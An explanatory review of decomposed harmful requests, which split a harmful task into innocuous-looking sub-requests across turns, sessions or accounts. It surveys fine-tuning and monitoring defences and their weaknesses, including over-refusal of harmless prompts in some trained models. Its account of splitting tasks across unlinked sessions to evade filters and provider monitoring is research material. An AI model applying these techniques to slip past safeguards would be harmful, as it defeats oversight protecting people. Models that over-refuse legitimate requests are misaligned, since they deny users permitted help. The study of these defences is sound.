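# Decomposed harmful requests and the limits of safety training within a conversation

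## What a decomposed request is and what safety training sees

A decomposed request is a harmful task that someone has split into smaller questions. Each sub-request looks acceptable alone, and the person achieves the task only by combining the answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, but a sub-request contains little evidence of harm, because ordinary users ask the same question for ordinary reasons. Researchers have responded by also training models on conversations whose parts add up to something harmful. How much this can help depends on how much of the split task the model has access to when it answers.

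Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, explain the structure of a decomposed request with a harmless robotics project, which a user splits into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Their example contains nothing to refuse, so suppose that a school holds a robot-building contest and has trained its homework chatbot to decline when a pupil asks it to design an entry. A pupil who wants a design anyway first asks which type of rechargeable cell can deliver a high current. The pupil then asks how much torque a wheel motor needs to push a two-kilogram vehicle up a 15-degree ramp, and finally how to calibrate a distance sensor that reads a few centimetres too long. With two driven wheels of three centimetres' radius, and ignoring friction, each motor needs about 0.08 newton-metres of torque. The pupil can use that figure and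 the motor's data sheet to find the current, then use the current and the cell type to size the battery pack. The corrected sensor readings can be used to time the robot's braking. No single reply contains a robot design, but the pupil now has most of one. Putting the answers together is called assembly, and the pupil can do it on paper or ask the chatbot to do it in a final message.

Experiments need a stricter definition. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include a task only if the service refuses it when a user asks outright and the attacker's own local model cannot complete it alone. The local model must also be able to split the task into at least two requests that would each pass a filter, and no single answer can be enough to complete the task. These conditions exclude tasks the attacker could do without the service and requests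 that an ordinary filter would catch. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, also calls the technique mosaic prompting.

### What the model reads

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is a conversation made up of turns. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, each request to generate text is "independent and stateless", and an application continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same procedure for Claude and adds that developers can include earlier replies that Claude didn't write. Whoever controls the application therefore also controls the conversation history the model receives.

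Both companies offer to store the history on their own servers. This saves the developer some work, but the model still takes the earlier conversation as input with each request, and OpenAI bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the chain as input. The context window limits how many tokens one request can hold, including the reply.

A new session starts with an empty history unless a memory feature adds something to it. With memory on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It does not retain every detail or search the user's history for every response. When the pupil asks about sensors on Thursday, the model may or may not have access to Monday's question about batteries.

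OpenAI has built one exception for safety, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide or self-harm. So a model can use an earlier session if the provider puts a record of it into the input. The notes so far cover only those two kinds of risk, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. It is unclear how well they would work there, because a question about battery chemistry gives no sign of harmful intent for a note to record, whereas people who are in distress or intend violence often do give some sign of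 it.

### What refusal training changes

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input x, the conversation so far, with a reply y that the developers want the model to give. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Refusal training is fine-tuning in which some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal and others pair an acceptable request with a helpful answer. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that human raters or another model score highly.

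Adjusting all of a model's weights, which may number many billions, takes a lot of computing power. Academic groups often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, a method Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses W + BA instead, up to a scaling factor. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number. If r is 8 and d and k are both 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or 1/256 as many. LoRA limits how much training can change the model but doesn't affect the model's input.

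The model can learn to react only to what is in x. If the pupil asks all three questions in one session, x includes the questions about the batteries, the motors and the sensor by the time the last one is asked, and a developer can write a training example in which the right reply to that history is to decline. If the pupil instead opens a new session for each question, x in the last session is just a question about a distance sensor, which another pupil might send word for word while doing physics homework. Such a question is a matched benign request, meaning that an ordinary user wants the same capability that the sub-request would supply.

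If 999 of 1,000 training examples with the sensor question contain an answer and one contains a refusal, the formula gives the lowest loss when the model refuses one time in a thousand, regardless of who is asking. Adding more refusals to the training set raises that share for both the cheat and the person doing homework, and each refusal of the person doing homework is a false block. Sun and colleagues conclude that, in general, better classification of the current request cannot remove this kind of ambiguity.

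Refusal training may also miss decomposed requests within a single session because its examples did not resemble them. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Speak Out of Turn* that the supervised safety data of the time came mostly from single exchanges, and that the multi-turn data used in reinforcement learning and adversarial testing tended to stay on one topic. A conversation that moves from batteries to motors to sensors resembles neither kind of data. That description is more than two years old, and OpenAI now reports training ChatGPT to recognise harmful intent from the surrounding conversation, with gains in safe responses of 50% on long single conversations about suicide and self-harm and 16% on those about harm to others. Developers can fix a gap in the examples by collecting better ones, but better examples do not help when the input lacks the relevant information.

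### Where the user asks the questions

A user can arrange the same sub-requests in three ways, which differ in what is visible to the model, the provider (the company that runs the model) and the user.

| Arrangement | What the model reads | What the provider can see | What the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The current sub-request and all earlier turns | The whole conversation | Every answer, and the option of asking the model to do the assembly |
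| Separate sessions of one account | The current sub-request, plus anything a memory feature adds | Every session of the account, for as long as the provider keeps the records | Every answer, for assembly outside the sessions |
| Separate accounts or providers | The current sub-request, plus anything remembered from that one account | Several histories with no sure sign that they belong together, and nothing that went to another company | Every answer, for assembly elsewhere |

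Within one session, the model and the provider have the same evidence, so safety training and an outside monitor could in principle do the same job. Once the pupil starts opening new sessions, the provider can have evidence that the model lacks. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no memories for later chats to use, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The provider could therefore compare the battery, motor and sensor questions even though the model never had more than one of them. Anthropic says it retains usage data on models that it designates for extra safeguards, including Claude Fable 5.2, because some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. Its API is otherwise eligible for zero data retention, and a customer with such an agreement leaves no history to search.

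When requests come from separate accounts, the provider also needs linkage, which is evidence that requests from different sessions or accounts come from one actor. Timing, network routing and similar wording can all provide some of this evidence. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link from the requests whose answers end up with one party. A service can fail to link requests from one person, or it can link requests from several people. If a pupil uses three accounts to get three answers, the school's system records them under three people. If a whole class shares one login, the system may find questions about batteries, motors and sensors in a single history when three children asked them for three different assignments. A rule that blocks this combination would miss the pupil who is cheating and block the class that isn't. If the pupil asks a different company's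 chatbot the motor question, even perfect records at the school will lack that part of the design.

### Escalation and hidden fragments

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce what its training should have made it refuse. Researchers often confuse decomposition with two similar kinds of jailbreak.

In gradual escalation, a user starts with innocent messages and moves by degrees to an openly forbidden request. The pupil chats about robots in general, then about last year's winning entries, and finally asks for a complete design. The chatbot would have declined that last message at the start, but the earlier turns make it seem a natural continuation. To measure how much those turns contribute, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *SoK*, a systematization of research on multi-turn jailbreaks. The attack success rate, the share of harmful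 tasks that the attacker completes, was 12% when they asked the harmful question directly, 18% when they kept rephrasing it after refusals, and 71% when they led up to it in stages. The rephrased attempts produced a conversation of comparable length, so length alone does not explain the jump. Escalation depends on the model having the earlier turns in its input, so it should be much less effective if the user starts a new session before the last message. A decomposed request works just as well across sessions, because each part is acceptable without any context.

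The other related attack hides fragments of one harmful sentence in a prompt and has the model rejoin them. The user splits only the wording of the request, and the model still carries out the whole forbidden task in one reply, so a filter that reads the reply has all the information it needs. The literature doesn't always distinguish this from splitting the task itself. Liao and colleagues, for instance, cite DrAttack, a 2024 method that breaks up and reconstructs a prompt in this way, as an example of decomposition alongside attacks that split the task. A practical test is to look for a single reply that is harmful when read alone. Successful escalation and hidden-fragment attacks both produce one, but a decomposed request does so only if the user asks the model to assemble the pieces.

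Li and colleagues made the most recent attempt to organise this field. Their literature search, which closed in August 2026, found 45 attack methods, which they sort by how the attacker organises the harmful aim. In dialogue escalation, the attacker shapes the content of the conversation; in strategy refinement, the attacker revises the plan of attack as replies come in; in trajectory branching, the attacker explores several related conversations and shares what is learned between them; and in session splitting, the attacker divides the task among isolated sessions. A method can belong to more than one category. They also distinguish whether a defender inspects the current turn, the full session, or several sessions that the defender has managed to link.

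This scheme classifies decomposition as a form of dialogue escalation when the task is split within one conversation, and as session splitting when it is split across conversations. That makes it harder to follow the same set of sub-requests from one arrangement to another. The scheme also groups separate sessions of one account with separate accounts, although a provider can connect sessions of one account far more easily. It does match how unevenly researchers have studied the subject. Li and colleagues list only three session-splitting attacks among their representative methods, and they ran no experiments on them because they found no implementation suited to controlled tests.

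### The work of 2024

The current line of research began with several papers in 2024. Glukhov and colleagues formalized how a combination of safe answers can leak forbidden information, and Jones and colleagues showed that an attacker can use a weaker model to pass harmless-looking subtasks to a stronger, safety-trained one. Zhou and colleagues worked within a single conversation. They broke each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into sub-questions, with an average of between 2 and 2.5 per request. They asked the model these in successive turns, then used a final turn to combine or invert the earlier answers.

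With GPT-4 as the target and another copy of GPT-4 as the judge, none of the original requests produced a harmful result when the researchers asked them directly. The rate was about 10% when they put all the sub-questions into one message, and 38 to 39% when they spread them over several turns, so both the splitting and the turns seem to have contributed. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe conversations, classified only 4 to 9% of the same multi-turn conversations as harmful. Zhou and colleagues also describe their sub-questions as mildly harmful, so many of them would fail the stricter definition that Sun and colleagues later adopted, under which every piece must pass a filter by itself. Because the assembly took place in the conversation, the model had both the earlier turns and a closing message that asked for the harmful whole.

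These conditions favour a defence that relies on training, and Zhou and colleagues proposed one. They thought it feasible to fine-tune models on multi-turn safety data to reject a line of questioning that is harmful as a whole. They were less confident about handling users skilled enough to make the sub-questions look almost unrelated. In that case, a model would have to work out for itself that the questions belong to one task.

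## Fine-tuning experiments on decomposed dialogues

*Speak Out of Turn* proposed fine-tuning models on harmful multi-turn conversations. Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea most directly in *MOCHA*, using requests for malicious code. They built a dataset of more than 10,000 such requests, many split over several turns, trained nine open models on most of it, and counted refusals before and after training.

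### MOCHA's conversations and training recipe

The requests cover 13 kinds of malware. The team collected 387 short phrases that each name a malicious aim and used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to expand them into 1,821 direct requests. The model then rewrote these as 5,430 disguised single messages and 3,601 conversations.

To make a conversation, the model had to split one harmful request into two to five coding subtasks that look as harmless as possible and together produce the same result. It also had to label each turn benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious, based on the conversation up to that point. If a school labelled its pupils' robot conversations this way, the battery question would be benign, the motor question might be slightly suspicious, and a final request to turn everything into a contest entry would be malicious.

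Every MOCHA conversation must contain at least two different labels, and about half of the conversations also use jailbreak strategies such as claiming an academic purpose. Wahed and colleagues describe the sequences as gradually escalating. In their explanatory example, several turns are openly suspicious when read alone, and the last turn asks the model to assemble the pieces. MOCHA therefore mixes decomposition with escalation, and that example would not meet Sun and colleagues' stricter definition.

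The training set has 6,721 single-turn and 3,363 multi-turn examples. Fine-tuning on refusals alone can damage a model's other skills, so the team added 10,000 ordinary coding tasks from three public collections, making about half of the training material harmless. They applied LoRA only to the four tables of weights in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates words at different positions in the input. They set the rank r to 32, scaled the correction BA by one half, and trained each model for one pass through the data.

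The paper does not describe the replies that the models learned to give. In the multi-turn examples, pairing every turn with a refusal would teach different behaviour from pairing only the turns labelled malicious with one. Outsiders can't easily check the replies, since *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts, reports that the training examples are available only on request.

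### Refusals before and after training

Wahed and colleagues used two test sets of 200 prompts each. One covers malware categories that also appear in the training set, and the other covers only logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a trigger), which they kept out of training. Together the sets contain 258 single messages and 142 conversations. A program counted an attack as failed if it found stock refusal phrases in the replies, and as successful if it found code. GPT-4o judged the conversations that contained neither.

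The paper gives separate multi-turn results for two of the nine models, the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks refused | 4.9% | 18.3% | 14.1% | 62.7% |
| Single-turn attacks refused | 50.8% | 72.9% | 68.2% | 90.3% |
| Known categories, all prompts refused | 43.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 88.5% |
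| Held-out category, all prompts refused | 26.0% | 44.5% | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| ActorAttack conversations refused | 46.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary coding problems solved at the first attempt | 76.0% | 74.2% | 80.1% | 79.3% |

After training, refusals in the 142 whole conversations rose from 7 to 26 for the smaller model and from 20 to 89 for the larger one. In more than a third of these multi-turn attacks, even the larger model still did not refuse. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the trained models, since the 95% ranges are roughly 13% to 25% for the smaller and 54% to 70% for the larger. But the paper gives one figure per model, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training. It is also unclear why the larger model gained so much more.

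After training, both models refused 57 more of the 258 single messages, a gain of 22.1 percentage points. This gain is described in an appendix as especially pronounced and over 30 points, but the accompanying table contradicts that. The multi-turn gain was 48.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, more than twice its single-turn gain, and 13.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, less than its single-turn gain. Training made both models refuse more in general, so the rise on conversations does not necessarily mean that they learned to combine intent across turns.

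In one published four-turn transcript, the larger model wrote code for the first two requests and declined the other two. In another, from the held-out category, it declined only the last request. Wahed and colleagues say that the model starts refusing once the context becomes explicitly malicious. The user keeps the code from the earlier turns, which would matter a great deal if that code were enough to assemble a harmful program elsewhere.

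The gains carried over to logic bombs. The smaller model improved by 18.5 points, against 19.5 in the known categories, and the larger one by 33 points, against 28.5. So the models did not simply memorise the malware categories in the training set. But the same generator wrote the logic-bomb conversations from the same instructions and jailbreak strategies, and 136 of the 200 logic-bomb prompts are single messages. The result is therefore evidence that the gains extend to a new topic, but much weaker evidence that they extend to a new way of splitting a task.

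ActorAttack is a harder test of transfer because other researchers designed it and its subjects go beyond code. It builds an innocent-looking conversation around people or things connected with a harmful target, then gradually moves towards the target. The 14-billion model's refusal rate rose by 25 points and the 7-billion model's by 8.5. This is evidence that MOCHA's training helps against escalation.

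Coding ability barely declined in these two models. The 500-million-weight Qwen model had the largest loss among the nine, with its average on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, falling from 50.0% to 46.1%. The average for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 55.6% to 58.9%. These problems test whether a model can still program, but they are a poor test for false blocks because none resembles a long, legitimate conversation about security software.

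### Cheaper alternatives and the headline figure

Wahed and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two defences that don't change the model's weights. The simpler one is a short instruction to put safety first and reject anything that appears malicious. Averaged over the two test sets, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 49.0% to 56.3%, far short of the 79.8% that fine-tuning achieved. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, though, the instruction raised refusals from 14.3% to 28.5%, nearly matching the 31.0% achieved with fine-tuning.

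The other alternative is a filter. At each turn, a classifier receives all the user's messages so far as one text, and if it labels them malicious, the model has to give a standard refusal.

| Defence | 7B, known categories | 7B, held-out | 14B, known categories | 14B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 26.0% | 60.0% | 38.0% |
| Filter | 57.5% | 42.0% | 69.5% | 56.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.5% | 44.5% | 88.5% | 71.0% |
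| Both | 71.5% | 54.0% | 91.0% | 77.5% |

For the smaller model, the filter achieved most of what fine-tuning did, as one might expect within a single session, where both have the same evidence. Fine-tuning worked much better than the filter for the larger model, and combining the two worked best for both models. These figures combine single messages with conversations, so we cannot tell how much the filter gained from having the earlier turns.

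The gain of "up to 32.4%" in the abstract comes from MaliciousGPT, an outside collection of single-turn prompts, and not from decomposed conversations. The results table lists it as the difference fine-tuning made across the nine models, but it appears to be an arithmetic error. The nine gains on MaliciousGPT add up to 226.7 points, which is an average of 25.2, and dividing by seven instead of nine gives 32.4. For MOCHA's own test sets, the average gain is 21.8 points in the prose and 24.9 in one table, while the figures for the individual models average 25.3. The results for individual models are a better guide than any of these summary figures.

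### Judging the conversation before replying

In the published transcripts, the model trained on MOCHA answers or refuses without first writing a judgement of the conversation. Several later defences add that step. Their papers report large reductions in successful attacks, but the tests are mostly on escalations.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present STREAM in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*. STREAM is a stateful monitor, a system outside the main model that judges a request together with earlier ones, in this case only those from the same session. Human annotators marked each turn in 2,177 attack conversations for signs of attack, type of harm and severity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning to support each human judgement, and the team fine-tuned a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on the result. When this moderator detects a risk, it adds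 a warning to the user's message, and the main model decides how to respond.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the main model, the average attack success rate fell from 83.3% to 40.7%. Kuo and colleagues report this as a reduction of 51.2%, which is a relative figure; the drop is about 43 percentage points. The same small model without the special training left the rate at 79.3%, so the annotated conversations were clearly useful. The average hides a very uneven result:

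- Crescendo, which starts innocently and builds on the model's own replies, fell from 88% to 18%.
- ActorAttack fell from 62% to 14%.
- X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan and revise the conversation, fell only from 100% to 90%.

All three lead the model towards harmful content, and an attack counted as successful only if another model gave the output the worst possible score for harmfulness. If a user had collected five harmless answers and combined them elsewhere, the test would have recorded a successful defence. The annotators also knew each attacker's aim before they read the first turn, whereas a deployed moderator has to infer it. Training on labels made with that knowledge could make a moderator treat opening questions that many ordinary users ask as suspicious.

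In *TRACE* (August 2026), Miah, Anika and colleagues trained the main model to make the judgement itself. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment that the user does not see. It checks the conversation for 11 signs of manipulation, including task-splitting. It then makes the best case for a benign reading and for an adversarial one, rates how plausible each is, and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The model answers fully at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

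The training data consists of 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that touch on sensitive subjects for harmless reasons. Miah and colleagues cut the conversations off at successive user messages to train the model to judge them before they ended. The model first learned to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. During reinforcement learning, it then produced eight assessments at the same point in a conversation, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The penalty for rating the risk one step too low was twice the penalty for rating it one step too high.

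TRACE lowered the average success rate of seven attack methods against Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the best competing defence lowered it to 31.4%. Two of the methods had not appeared in training, and their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. False blocks did not increase on two sets of harmless but sensitive prompts, where the model complied fully 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.0% before training. These are single prompts, so they don't show how the model treats a legitimate conversation that resembles a harmful task split across turns.

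Most of TRACE's test attacks are escalations. X-Teaming's plans, for example, end with a request for the harmful target, as does the foot-in-the-door method, which was new to the model. Some of the others involve splitting the request. Chain-of-Attacks works through sequences of innocent-looking sub-requests, and ActorAttack uses its closing turns to gather what came before. But the attacker still wants the finished product from the model, so the pieces are assembled within the conversation.

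TRACE's scoring rules also limit its use against a clean decomposition. A score of 3 applies when the conversation is heading somewhere harmful but a normal answer to the current message would not be harmful. The model must then give general help without operational detail, and during reinforcement learning an outright refusal earns the lowest possible reward for the reply. If the school's chatbot followed these rules and had inferred that the pupil was designing a contest entry, it would explain in general terms why distance sensors need calibrating. It would refuse only if the pupil's purpose had become obvious from the conversation as a whole. This is a sensible way to treat the child who is doing physics homework, but it also means that a careful attacker may still get partial answers to every question.

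*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reduced the assessment to two lines. Before writing its reply, the model states the user's underlying intent and then whether it will comply or refuse. The researchers knew whether each training conversation came from a harmful or a harmless request, so a simple rule could check the decision. The model earned a reward of 1 if its decision on the last turn matched the known answer and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. A variant used a classifier to judge the reply instead.

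With the simple rule, the average share of attacks that ended safely rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Conversations written by human attackers remained the hardest for both models. On those, the Llama model improved from 38.0% to 58.5% with the simple rule and to 71.1% with the classifier.

The models refused far more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. On XSB, a similar set, the Llama model's rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 15.6% to 56.8%. Ma and colleagues call this "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the change, since both models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB.

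They also removed one line at a time to find out which mattered. Without the decision line, the model did worse against the human-written attacks than it had before any training. Removing the statement of intent reduced safety much less and mainly caused more false blocks. So most of the protection came from committing to a decision early, and the written analysis of intent mainly helped the model make that decision accurately.

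These attacks are also escalations. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed scripts in which the last turn makes the harmful request, and they rewarded only that turn because the earlier ones are innocuous. When they spread the reward over all the turns, the model became less safe. In a decomposed request that meets the strict definition, the last turn may be as innocuous as the first, in which case no single turn is clearly the one to refuse.

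### Training on decompositions for agents

Newer work that trains specifically on decompositions deals with agents, which are models that use tools to act on files, databases or other systems. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) present a method called ReDiR. They split a harmful task into requests that individually look harmless, let an unprotected agent work through them, and stop it just before it responds to the last one. They discard the example if the damage has already happened by then.

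Dai and colleagues show the model the whole task stated openly, check that its response is safe, and use that response as the target when the same model is given the split version. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train an added encoder, which compresses the conversation and tool results into an internal signal that the model receives before each action. Training also includes harmless tasks, on which the agent's behaviour should stay the same.

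This comes closer than MOCHA to training a model to combine intent, because the encoder has to recover from scattered requests the intent that the model would have detected in a single one. In tests on three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, the attack success rate fell below 8%, compared with about 20% to 34% under the strongest competing defence. Although the encoder was trained on one type of tool, it kept the rate below 7% on eight other types.

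*TwinGate* (2026) uses a much larger set of decompositions, covering more than 8,600 harmful aims, but uses it to train a monitor outside the model. ReDiR works within one session, and it has an advantage with agents that it would not have with a chatbot. Suppose a pupil has an agent save a battery specification and a motor specification, then tells it to merge them and submit the design to the contest. The agent has to assemble the design itself, so there is a final action to prevent, and the whole history is available at that point. If the pupil asks only for the two specifications and merges them at home, the agent never reaches that action.

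## Tests of whether trained models combine intent across turns

A model that refuses more multi-turn attacks after fine-tuning may have learned to infer the joint purpose of turns that look harmless one by one, or only to react more strongly to a single suspicious turn. Either change raises the refusal rate, but only combining turns helps against a decomposed request in which every turn is acceptable.

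Suppose the school fine-tunes its chatbot on conversations with pupils who cheat, and the chatbot then declines a question about calibrating a distance sensor. If it declines because the pupil has already asked about batteries and motors, it has combined the turns. But the pupil may also have written in the same message that the sensor has to work by Saturday's contest. A chatbot that has learned to react to the word "contest" would decline that message even at the start of a new conversation, and the pupil could get an answer by leaving the word out.

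### Suspicious turns in MOCHA

MOCHA cannot settle whether its models learned to combine intent across turns or to recognize suspicious wording in a single turn. Wahed and colleagues designed every conversation to include at least two of the four labels, so each has at least one turn rated slightly suspicious or worse. The labels don't show whether a turn was rated that way because of its own wording or because of the turns before it.

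Another problem is that about half of the conversations contain jailbreak wording. This wording draws on the same list of 17 strategies as the disguised single messages in the training set, so a model could learn to recognise it without seeing a conversation. A separate refusal rate for the conversations without this wording would have been informative, but Wahed and colleagues report only a combined rate.

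Their remark that refusals start once the context is explicitly malicious would suggest that the model reacts to openly bad turns, but their transcripts are less clear. In one, the first request that the model declines is for a feature that ordinary backup programs have, and nothing in its wording is openly malicious. The model may have combined it with the earlier requests. Sending the same request in a new session would help test this, because a refusal there would mean that the earlier turns were not needed.

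A comparison of training sets would also have helped, but Wahed and colleagues report no model trained only on the single messages or only on the conversations. Their appendix on single-turn and multi-turn fine-tuning only compares how the same trained models did on the two kinds of test prompt. If training on the single messages alone had produced the same gain on multi-turn attacks, that gain could not have come from practice at combining turns.

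The training mix also contains no harmless multi-turn conversations, because its 10,000 ordinary coding tasks come from collections of single instructions. A model could therefore have reduced its training loss by learning to refuse the later messages of any programming conversation. The tests would not have exposed this behavior, because they contain no conversation in which an ordinary developer asks for the same functions over several turns. It would even have improved the results on ActorAttack, because all the conversations there are harmful.

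### Counting one refusal as a failed attack

The scoring makes the refusal rates even harder to interpret. Wahed and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the conversation contained a stock refusal and as successful if it contained code, but they do not say which took priority when it contained both. Their published transcripts from the trained model do contain both. Refusals probably took priority, since they present those transcripts as successful defences.

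If refusal takes priority, a single refusal anywhere in the conversation counts as complete protection. If a chatbot answered a pupil's questions about the battery, the motors and the sensor but refused to provide a finished design, the results would record a failed attempt to cheat, even though the pupil could still finish the design on paper. If code took priority instead, the published rates would leave out every conversation in which the model answered at first and then refused.

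Because a refusal at any turn counts, a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to refuse. If a model refuses each turn with probability p, regardless of the other turns, it refuses at least one of n turns with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five turns, this gives a refusal rate of 14% when p is 3% and 63% when p is 18%, almost exactly the 14-billion-parameter model's rates before and after training. Training could therefore have produced the whole gain by making the model more reluctant about every message, without teaching it to use earlier ones.

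This calculation is only an illustration. MOCHA's conversations have two to five turns, so p would have to be somewhat higher. The refusals in the published transcripts also come towards the end instead of at random. But the reported scores don't rule it out.

### Evidence from other attacks and from intermediate turns

Some results suggest that trained models combine intent across turns. MOCHA's models improved against ActorAttack, which they probably would not have done if they had learned only the vocabulary of malware. But ActorAttack escalates, so a model can refuse it by reacting to the later turns alone.

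If training taught models to combine intent in general, the gains should carry over from one attack method to another. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways and measured how often three multi-turn attacks succeeded. SafeMT is a training set from the team behind ActorAttack, and MUSE-D is a defence built from conversations produced by an attack called MUSE-A. The third attack is an automated attacker that He and colleagues trained themselves. (They call their method TRACE, but it is unrelated to the defence of the same name by Miah and colleagues.)

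| Training | ActorAttack succeeds | MUSE-A succeeds | Automated attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% |
| New method, openly harmful turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| New method, with latent-risk turns | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

SafeMT and MUSE-D each worked best against the attack it was built from. MUSE-D almost stopped MUSE-A but cut ActorAttack's success rate by only about a third. This suggests that the model had learned to recognize one type of attack more than to combine a user's intent across turns. The new method transferred better, since its training conversations came from neither ActorAttack nor MUSE-A.

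The last two rows of the table are the most directly relevant to combination. He and colleagues took conversations in which their attacker had succeeded, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and had the model write its final reply again. If the new reply was no longer harmful, the attack had depended on the removed exchange. They called such an exchange a latent-risk turn if the model's answer in it was acceptable by itself. A motor question would be a latent-risk turn if the chatbot answered it properly and could not have produced the contest entry without that exchange.

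He and colleagues collected 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 openly harmful ones, and wrote a better reply for each. For a harmful turn, the better reply is a refusal or a safe alternative. For a latent-risk turn, it still answers the question but leaves out details that would make later misuse easier and limits the answer to legitimate uses. Training then made the model more likely to give the better reply than the original one. To measure what the latent-risk turns contributed, they also trained a version without those turns.

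Adding these turns lowered the average attack success rate from 9.64% to 9.01%. These percentages correspond to 159 tasks per attack, or a drop from 46 to 43 successes in 477 attempts. ActorAttack had three fewer successes, the automated attacker had one fewer, and MUSE-A had one more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Success rates on single-turn jailbreaks fell by a similar amount, about 0.3 percentage points, although these attacks have no earlier turns to combine.

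He and colleagues attribute the improvement to earlier intervention in the conversation, but the figures are too close to support that. They also count an attack as successful only when the model gives a harmful reply. If the model learned to give narrower answers to innocuous questions, this measure would mostly miss it, and they report no test of how the model answers the same questions in ordinary conversations.

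### How hard it is to combine harmless requests

Models can struggle to combine turns even when the user wants them to. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split 31 ordinary instructions into two to eight pieces each, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The best performance of the two models tested fell slightly and they became much less reliable, even when an instruction had only two pieces. Splitting it further made little difference, and the only effective remedy was to give the model everything at once.

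The experiment dates from May 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. But an attacker who splits a task gives the model less help than this simulated user did. Someone who reveals an instruction piece by piece wants the model to put the pieces together, whereas the cheating pupil has good reason not to mention that the questions belong to one project. Catching the pupil is easier in one way, because the model only has to recognise the project, not carry it out.

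Sun and colleagues tested a model without requiring it to keep track of a conversation. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with no special training for this purpose, a small set of requests and asked it directly whether the set completes a task. On 120 scenarios from separate families of tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.758.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen complete set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This judge ranked about three in four such pairs correctly. To block every complete set, a service would need a score threshold so low that it would also block 48.3% of the incomplete sets.

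The difficulty of this test depends on how Sun and colleagues made the incomplete sets, which they do not describe. If those sets came from unrelated subjects, the judge could have done fairly well by recognising the topic. The result of 0.758 would be more impressive if each set lacked only one necessary request. Training might also improve the result, so 0.758 is a starting point for models that have not been trained on the task.

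In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for a sign of harmful intent. They calculated how the weights would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure", then compared the direction of that change with the average direction for known harmful prompts. They tested this method on 537 human-written jailbreak conversations and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs.

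For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.810, while scoring all of the user's messages together gave 0.738. The added context weakened the signal, as one would expect if this model mainly responds to individual suspicious messages. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the messages together (0.591) than separately (0.561), but both scores are close to chance.

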